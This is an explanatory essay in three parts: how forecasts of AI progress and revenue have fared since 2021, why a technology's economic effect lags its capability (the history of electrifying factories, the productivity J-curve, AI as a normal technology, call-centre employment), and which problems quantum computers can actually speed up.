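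In April 2026 the group turned to an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which it defines as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long a time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo also now required AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, instead of three.

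By August they wanted a measure that didn't depend on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time needed = T × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

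Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and T at five months. That gives 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, which leads to a forecast of May 2028. The estimate of T is the weak one. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would make T about two months, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Using the full model and other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 and Lifland gave January 2030.

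The largest change came in November, after METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The new figure was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had spent most of the year describing as too fast.

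The group's members now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%. The members also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Others have revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

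METR's assessment was the main reason for this update. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the model's August forecast will look much less wrong. The group says its analysis of where the model went wrong is preliminary.

Kokotajlo moved his dates later several times in a row during 2025, then earlier three times in a row in 2026. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. These runs could be chance, but they suggest that he revised his dates too little each time.

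### Scores too low, deployment too high?

Commentators often describe AI forecasts as too low on test scores and too high on real-world use. The results fit only partly:

| | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | MATH, MMLU, Cybench and OSWorld; FrontierMath for 2026 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified for 2025 |
| Use and effects | AI revenue; share of work done with AI | Little effect on GDP or employment by 2026 | Robotaxis; radiologists; public concern |

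SWE-bench Verified is a clear exception in the top row, since both the readers' survey and *AI 2027* overestimated it. Time horizons were briefly another exception. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon less than a third as long.

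Revenue is the main exception in the bottom row. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. However, Todd's median forecast of the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. He also reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

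The predictions about how AI would be used that failed badly were that it would replace people in an entire job. A hospital can pay for software that reads scans without laying off a radiologist, so AI revenue can grow quickly while the profession stays the same size. The word "deployment" covers both selling the software and replacing the workers, which makes the pattern in past forecasts look tidier than it is.

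The 2022 tournament is evidence that the same people can underestimate progress in one technology and overestimate it in another. Its superforecasters, who were too pessimistic about AI progress, expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

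### Why the forecasts missed

Most of these forecasters could calculate exponential growth, so exponential growth bias may not explain their errors. In the 2022 tournament, one team started from a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition software over seven years and correctly calculated that the same pace would bring a further 8.7-fold gain in four years and a 222-fold gain in ten. Another team objected that such a rate "is often very hard to sustain" and usually falls back towards the average.

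Their reasons for expecting low spending were similar. Hadshar quotes participants who thought the days of "easy money" might be over and that language models would run short of training text. One team noticed that costs were already far below an older trend, which implied that the largest training run of 2021 would cost at least $200 million. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. These forecasters had considered rapid growth and found reasons to doubt it, so their low forecasts reflected caution rather than growth bias.

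The forecasts of AI revenue support the same conclusion. They covered a single year, which left little room for errors in compounding. Many respondents doubled or tripled the revenue figure the survey gave them, as past growth suggested. That figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. Cotra's January calculation was also correct for the growth rate she assumed.

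Todd is the best example of growth bias, by his own account. He hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. But he gives more weight to another cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

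The tournament's longest-range forecasts are harder to explain as caution about a single trend. Hadshar put the participants' answers on spending and efficiency into an Epoch AI model of when AI will transform the economy, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. With the superforecasters' answers, the model gave a 53% chance of this by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, they said 3.75%. For all experts, the model gave 65% and the direct answer was 16%. Participants may have had good reasons to distrust the model. They may also have been reluctant, like the people in Meikle's experiments, to accept conclusions that followed from their own growth rates.

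The choice of question explains part of the rest, because a new test leaves current AI plenty of room to improve. Odds of success again give a fairer comparison than raw scores. The median forecast in the 2025 survey implied that the odds of success would roughly triple on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. They rose 8.5-fold on Cybench and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. So forecasters were roughly right about the general pace but couldn't tell which test's scores would improve faster. Many had also guessed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

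The errors are more consistent with caution than with growth bias. Some of that caution was a reaction to earlier hype, as with Lifland's date of 2060, but much of it came from the ordinary expectation that unusually fast growth will slow down, which mostly hasn't happened in AI since 2021.

### Comparing the methods

In the tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Both rules benefited because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it was still no better than extending the trend.

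Forecasters who extrapolate trends still have to choose which trend to extend. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores were rising very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that size alone would not bring much progress. Extending that trend would not have predicted the 50% score eighteen months later. Cotra used the long-run trend in time horizons, but the recent, faster one would have given a more accurate forecast.

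Surveys of AI researchers cover more people and more kinds of question, but respondents have been slow to update their forecasts as AI has improved. In a 2016 survey, researchers were fairly well calibrated, though they expected too much of robots and game-playing AI and too little of language models. By mid-2022 their forecasts were less accurate. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

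Wording also changes the answers a great deal. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median for the full automation of all jobs was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that the second question also requires companies to adopt the technology, but the 69 years between the two dates is a long time for adoption. Such a survey is better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when these milestones will be reached.

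Tournaments should improve forecasts because they reward accuracy and make participants argue with each other. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than members of the public. On AI, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were too low. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so we can't use it to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

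Scenario models are the most detailed forecasts and the easiest to get wrong. A mistake in a single graph changed how progress appeared to compare with *AI 2027*, from on schedule to a third too slow. But *AI 2027* made so many specific predictions that its forecasters could find and correct such errors. By August 2026, they estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That made *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts available, even though they had called it a fast case.

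The heads of AI companies, whom many people dismissed as salesmen, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18. They had better information than outsiders, but also a commercial reason to sound confident. One of their larger predictions can soon be checked. In March 2025, as Sarma and colleagues report, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

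## Why capability and economic effect move at different speeds

A new technology's economic effect depends on its users as well as its makers, and users often have to change a great deal before it helps them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who proposed the idea of a general-purpose technology, explained in the 1995 version of their paper why those changes tend to come late.

### Makers and users wait for each other

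A chip maker earns more from improving its chips if other companies are designing products around them, and those companies earn more from redesigning their products if better chips are on the way. Neither side gets the full benefit of its own spending, because some of it goes to the other.

Suppose a maker and a user can each invest $50 million, and they share the proceeds equally. The proceeds are $160 million if both invest and $40 million if only one does.

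| | User invests | User waits |
|---|---|---|
| Maker invests | Each gains $30 million | Maker loses $30 million, user gains $20 million |
| Maker waits | Maker gains $20 million, user loses $30 million | Neither gains anything |

Both companies invest if each expects the other to, and both wait if each expects the other to wait. Higher costs make the problem worse. If investing cost each company $70 million, a company certain that its partner would invest would make $10 million by investing too and $20 million by waiting. Both would therefore wait, although they would have made $10 million each if both had invested.

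A general-purpose technology has users in many industries. Each user that invests gives the maker a bigger market and more reason to improve the technology. That helps all the other users, but none of them pays for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary markets may therefore innovate "too little, too late". The gains are also uneven, because only some industries can profit from an early version. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) recounts that the first factories to run on electric motors were in industries such as clothing, textiles and printing, which needed clean and steady power.

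### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of such a delay in a 1990 paper. He defended the comparison with computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Thomas Edison's first central power stations date from the early 1880s, and a factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. David's and Devine's figures show how slowly American manufacturers followed:

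| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The share passed 50% around 1920, nearly 40 years after the first power stations.

In a steam-driven factory, shafts hanging from the ceiling carried power to the machines. They turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

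Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor didn't change. In factories that used a lot of power, steam was usually still cheaper.

Some manufacturers then installed several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. This let them stop one department without stopping the others, and they typically burned 20–25% less coal. But energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving would have cut total costs by less than 1%.

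The big gains came with *unit drive*, which put a separate motor on each machine. It usually cost more to install, because every motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Together, the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group of machines. But engineers could now remove the shafts, place machines in the order of the work, move them when the work changed and run cranes overhead. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper.

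In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on driving machinery with electric motors. Output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

These gains appeared in national statistics two decades later. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, and 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, rose by 52% in the second of those decades. David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive.

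Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. They already had working engines and shafts, and grid power was expensive or unavailable in many places. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that electricity later became cheaper and more reliable, and that new limits on immigration made American workers more expensive.

### What factory records show

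Crocker's figures came from manufacturers who chose to report their results, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 to compare productivity changes at mills that electrified and mills that didn't. Electrification raised output per worker by 10%. It raised *total factor productivity*, the output a business gets from a given combination of inputs such as labour and machinery, by 9%. This method controls for lasting differences between mills, such as better management, but not for other improvements an owner made at the same time.

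Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain. The mills didn't add night shifts or make noticeably better products, so Damron credited the rearrangement of the machines. He had no floor plans to confirm it, but factories that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. In other industries, the gain was smaller when he followed established factories over time than when he compared all factories, many of them new.

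Damron's records also suggest that a lack of money and infrastructure slowed factories' adoption of electricity. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those over 70 kilometres away. Corporations adopted it more often than partnerships or individual owners did, mainly because they had more capital.

Electrification explains only part of the boom of the 1920s. Damron cites estimates that it produced between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in that decade. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), points out that productivity grew in many sectors at once and gives the credit to America's tolerance of "creative destruction", in which new businesses displace old ones. We would also expect widespread growth from a general-purpose technology, so this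 is weak evidence against David, but it is a reason not to treat the motor as the only cause.

### Are computers like motors?

David was trying to explain what became known as Solow's paradox. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

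Economists offered three explanations: the statistics missed the gains, people had oversold computers, or the gains needed more time. There was evidence for each. A 24-hour telephone line for airline bookings, for example, helps travellers without raising the airline's measured output. Daniel Sichel estimated that computers and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in 1987–1993 because they were such a small part of the economy. But their small share doesn't explain why productivity growth from all other sources had nearly stopped.

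David favoured the third explanation. Many companies bought personal computers but kept their mainframes, and used the new machines as terminals for the old ones. Like a motor turning the old shafts, this added equipment without changing how people worked.

Jack Triplett, another economist, objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices, so the timing of one revolution was a poor guide to the timing of the other. David replied with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, which include software, fell 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electricity over the first half of the century. He also found that computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, while the share of factory power from motors that drove machinery grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914.

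That match is less impressive than it looks, because David extrapolated the 1997 figure from growth in the early 1990s. He warned that such matches are probably coincidences and that nobody could use them to predict how computers would spread. He claimed only that around 1990 it was too early to conclude that computers had failed.

Productivity growth in the United States picked up in the late 1990s, but the increase didn't last. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 developed countries. In Australia, output per hour grew 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.2% from 2005 to 2021. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology didn't measure up to electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau disagreed and expected growth to rise in the first half of this century, as it had after electrification, but so far Gordon's view has held up better.

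### The productivity J-curve

Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to develop new processes and train their staff. National accounts record a new machine as an investment, but they miss much of this other spending. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed how this omission makes productivity figures too low at first and too high later.

Suppose a company has inputs of 100 and normally sells output of 100. For two years it assigns a tenth of its resources to redesigning its work. Each year's redesign creates an asset worth 10 that adds 3 to output in every later year.

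| Year | Output sold | Unmeasured investment | Contribution of earlier redesign | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 10 | 3 | 93 | 100 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 6 | 106 | 100 |

Measured productivity is output sold divided by the visible inputs, which stay at 100. The last column adds the unmeasured investment to output and the contribution of earlier redesign to inputs, which gives 103/103 in year 2. The company's true productivity never changes, yet a statistician would report a slump in year 1 and a boom in year 3. On a chart, this dip and rise looks like a J.

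Brynjolfsson and two colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than official figures showed by the end of 2017, because those figures missed investment related to computers and software. An earlier version of their paper put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. Together, the estimates imply that counting this investment would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over those 13 years. That is a substantial correction, but small beside a slowdown like Australia's, which was a full percentage point. The earlier version also found that the effects of AI were "small but growing" in 2018.

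The J-curve makes low measured productivity hard to interpret. Companies may be investing in changes that will pay off later, or they may be wasting their money.

### Amara's law

*Amara's law* holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute and the Institute for the Future.

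Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* gives economic reasons why people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In the short run, engineers overlook how hard it is for organisations to buy a product, connect it to what they already have and train people to use it. In the long run, they can't foresee what thousands of other businesses will build around it. The main example is digital music, where the MP3 format made songs easy to send over the internet before there were licences or payment systems for doing so, and record companies' revenues fell. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the whole industry.

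David described a similar error as "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. He thought their disappointed audiences then tend to dismiss the technology altogether.

Amara's law is difficult to test because it doesn't define the short run or the long run. Digitopoly supports it with examples, but examples tend to come from technologies that eventually succeeded. A proper test would choose technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, then compare forecasts with their actual effects after, say, two years and 20 years. The forecasts of AI made since 2021 don't fit the law very well. Promises of robotaxis were too early, which fits the law, but forecasters also underestimated AI revenue only a year ahead.

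### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important, as electricity and the internet are. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they separate three stages, each with its own limits on speed. Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal research. Developing a better language model is *invention*, building a research tool on it is *innovation*, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is *diffusion*.

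Mistakes slow the adoption of new technology in fields such as medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whom doctors have missed. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old.

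Outside such fields, people and organisations still need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The corresponding estimate of its effect on labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made people 25% more productive during the hours they used it. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI developers can't train a model on it in advance. They have to learn from use in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

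Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so a model with a much longer time horizon wouldn't refute it. They also expect automated work to become cheap and people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do.

### Could AI do the adapting?

People who expect AI to spread much faster than electric motors argue that a capable AI system could redesign a workplace around itself, which a motor couldn't. It could rewrite a company's software, plan new procedures and teach the staff. It could also use the company's existing programs and documents, much as a new employee would. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* goes further and questions whether history is any guide, because AI may take over the mental work that people turned to when machines replaced muscle power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption will be slow where safety is critical, but rejects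 the idea that AI is merely a new tool.

The disagreement turns largely on how much of the delay consists of work that AI can do. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra processor cores, applies here too. Suppose that adopting a technology normally takes 30 years and that AI does part of the work ten times as fast:

| Share of the delay that AI can speed up | Time to adopt |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13.8 years |
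| 95% | 4.4 years |

With 60%, the remaining 12 years of delay would make up most of the total even if AI did its part instantly.

History suggests that much of the delay can remain even with better planning, which wouldn't have connected a remote North Carolina factory to the grid or paid for its motors. Companies adopting AI also have to settle who is liable for its errors, satisfy regulators and persuade managers to give up control. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will just do away with human institutions. Even at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, progress has sped up far less than the writing of code.

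But AI requires far less new equipment from its users than electricity did. An office worker can start using it on an existing computer, whereas a mill owner had to buy motors and wiring. The historical record is therefore good evidence that adoption will take longer than enthusiasts expect, but weaker evidence that it will take 40 years. For now, the 80% work horizons that OpenAI and Google report on their own tasks are minutes long, too short for AI to reorganise a company without close supervision.

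### The evidence in 2026

Use of AI at work has grown since 2024, reaching 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 by Todd's figure. If people were still 25% more productive while using it, output per worker would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. Spread over three years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity.

Employment figures give earlier hints. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring in America rather than raising unemployment. A company that stops replacing people who leave can shrink without laying anyone off, which mainly hurts people looking for a first job. *Employment* (Revelio Labs, 2026) estimates that the American economy added 56,900 jobs in September, led by public administration, health care and construction, but one month of data can't show why hiring was modest.

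Goldman Sachs found that job growth has slowed more in industries with greater exposure to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the South Korean news report *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026). Call centres and entry-level jobs stood out. But the slowdown dates from the second half of 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November, so something other than generative AI must have started it.

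Call centres are the clearest case so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

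That split makes a general slump in office work an unlikely explanation, although it doesn't prove that AI is responsible. Companies do intend to use AI this way. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. Only 10.8% of the workers who change jobs move into better-paid roles such as technical support or software, and half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

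In the Philippines, by contrast, the national contact-centre association reported in June that full-time employment had risen 4%, or by about 65,000 workers, to 1.68 million (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts the industry's growth with Sam Altman's statement that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping overseas call centres expand, Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

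Both sets of figures could be right. Companies in rich countries may be moving the remaining work to cheaper places, so the Philippines gains jobs while the world loses them. The Philippine total also covers business services other than answering calls, and it comes from an association that wants to present the industry as healthy. Still, the industry is growing in one of the largest call-centre countries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots have already replaced its workers there. A worldwide fall of roughly 2% a year is a gradual decline.

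### What each view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their view, and people who expect rapid adoption disagree about how rapid it will be. Their arguments imply roughly the following for the next few years:

| | Diffusion takes decades | AI speeds up its own adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | Rises gradually | Multiplies |
| Productivity growth | Stays near its recent rate | Becomes clearly faster |
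| Call-centre jobs | Shrink slowly, with some countries still growing | Fall faster each year, including in the Philippines |
| Medicine and other high-risk fields | Lag by decades | Lag by years |

The J-curve implies weak measured productivity while companies reorganise, followed by a surge that exaggerates the true gain. Weak productivity over the next two or three years would therefore fit the J-curve, the slow-diffusion view, or a technology that businesses had overrated. Company records could separate these explanations sooner than national statistics. If AI resembles the electric motor, companies that have redesigned their work around it should pull ahead of those that only bought subscriptions, just as fully electrified factories outperformed those that kept some of their steam or water power.

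## What quantum computers speed up and what they do not

Moore's law made every basic operation cheaper, and for decades faster too, so almost any program gained from it. A quantum computer's basic operations are far slower and more expensive than a chip's. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, this is unlikely to change, so a quantum computer can outperform a chip only on problems that it solves in far fewer operations. Yet people often expect quantum computers to be the next generation of ordinary computers and to restart Moore's law now that chips are improving more slowly. The BBC interviewed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about quantum computing for a segment on Moore's law (Aaronson, *Podcasts!*, 2025).

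### Qubits and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* has two numbers, called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the square of each amplitude's size is the probability of that result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out as well as add up. This is called *interference*.

A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit that is certainly 0 into one with two amplitudes of 0.71, so a measurement is equally likely to give 0 or 1. If the computer applies the gate again without measuring, the qubit goes back to being certainly 0, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. This happens because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 both have +½, which add up to 1.

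The state of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, and a quantum computer can apply a calculation to every possible answer in one pass. This is where the idea of "trying all the answers at once" comes from. But measuring the qubits returns a single answer at random, which is no better than guessing. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, points to Holevo's theorem, which limits what anyone can read out of n qubits to about n ordinary bits. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and programmers know how to do that only for certain kinds of problem.

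### Factoring, simulation and search

The most famous of these is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does this by exploiting a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of that period is two, and 7 squared is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

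For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is usually so long that no ordinary computer could list it. A quantum computer puts a huge range of positions in the pattern into superposition, so that each has a non-zero amplitude, and interference cancels the results that don't fit the period. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the quantum computer's work by roughly eight. With the number field sieve, the standard classical method, doubling the length from 1,024 bits to 2,048 multiplies the work by about a billion.

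The exponential speed-up claimed for Shor's algorithm is relative to the best known classical methods. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method can't exist, though *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts the long failure to find one as strong evidence that none exists. Rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI company had found such a method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November.

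Simulating molecules and materials is a more natural use, because they obey the same quantum rules as the computer. An exact description of 100 particles with two states each takes 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, which no ordinary memory could hold. A quantum computer can represent the particles with 100 qubits. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating how a chain of 100 magnetic particles changes over time would take about two hours on a quantum computer with 370,000 physical qubits, compared with about 100 years using the classical methods it tested.

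This speed-up also has limits. Physicists believe that finding a material's lowest-energy state is hard in general, even for quantum computers. People who simulate materials on classical computers also rarely need an exact description of the state. *Roadblocks and Opportunities* describes a quantum simulation of a magnet that beat brute-force classical methods, but researchers later reproduced its results on classical computers by making better use of the problem's structure. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, concede that few simulation problems have both a convincingly established speed-up for typical cases and an answer that anyone can check.

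Searching needs the least structure and offers the smallest gain. Suppose that one of a trillion possibilities is right and the only way to find it is to test them. An ordinary computer needs half a trillion tests on average. Lov Grover's algorithm, from 1996, needs

(π/4) × √N = 0.785 × √1,000,000,000,000 = about 785,000 steps

Every possibility starts with an amplitude of one millionth. Each step reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first adds about two millionths to the right answer's amplitude. After 1,000 steps that amplitude is about 0.002, which gives a 4 in a million chance of measuring the right answer. The chance reaches 50% after about 393,000 steps and almost 100% after 785,000. If the computer keeps going, the chance falls back to near zero by 1.57 million steps.

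When a quantum computer searches a list with no structure, the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of possibilities. This is called a *quadratic* speed-up, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better on such a list. A quantum computer therefore cannot simply try all the answers at once, which would take only one step.

### How slow operations use up the gain

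Whether 785,000 steps take less time than half a trillion depends on how long each step takes. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that one basic logic operation on a superconducting quantum computer would take about 170 microseconds, mostly because of error correction. An ordinary processor does a comparable operation in a third of a nanosecond, about half a million times faster.

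If each test in the trillion-item search takes just 100 such operations, a Grover step lasts 17 milliseconds and the search takes 3.7 hours, compared with an average of 4.6 hours on a single ordinary processor. But the classical search is easy to divide up, and 1,000 processors would finish it in 17 seconds. The quantum computer would be faster than those 1,000 processors only on searches that take it at least about four months.

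Babbush and colleagues gave a general formula for the running time at which the two kinds of computer draw level:

break-even time = tQ × (S × tQ / tC)^(1/(d − 1))

Here tQ and tC are the times for one quantum and one classical step, S is the speed-up from using many classical processors, and d is 2 for a quadratic speed-up, 3 for a cubic one and 4 for a quartic one. They applied it to simulated annealing, a common method for finding good solutions to problems with many interacting choices. For a problem with 512 variables, tQ is 440 milliseconds and tC is 7 nanoseconds:

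| Quantum speed-up | Against one processor | Classical side 1,000 times faster | Classical side a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known quantum algorithm for this problem. The other two rows show how much would change if somebody found a better algorithm.

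Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, using assumptions more favourable to quantum computers. They compared a hypothetical future machine, with 10,000 logical qubits and operations of 10 microseconds, with one classical chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100. They then calculated how complicated each test could be if the quantum computer had to beat the chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speed-up, each test could contain at most 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit numbers. The limit rises to 45,800 with a cubic speed-up and 2.8 million with a quartic one.

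An exponential speed-up easily makes up for slow quantum operations. If each extra particle doubles the classical work, about 33 more particles offset operations that are ten billion times slower than classical ones.

Faster quantum operations would shorten the break-even time. In the annealing example, with the classical computation sped up 1,000 times, Babbush and colleagues found that quantum operations ten times as fast would still leave a break-even time of 8.8 years. Operations a hundred times as fast would reduce it to 32 days. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to shorten running times by using more qubits or taking on harder engineering.

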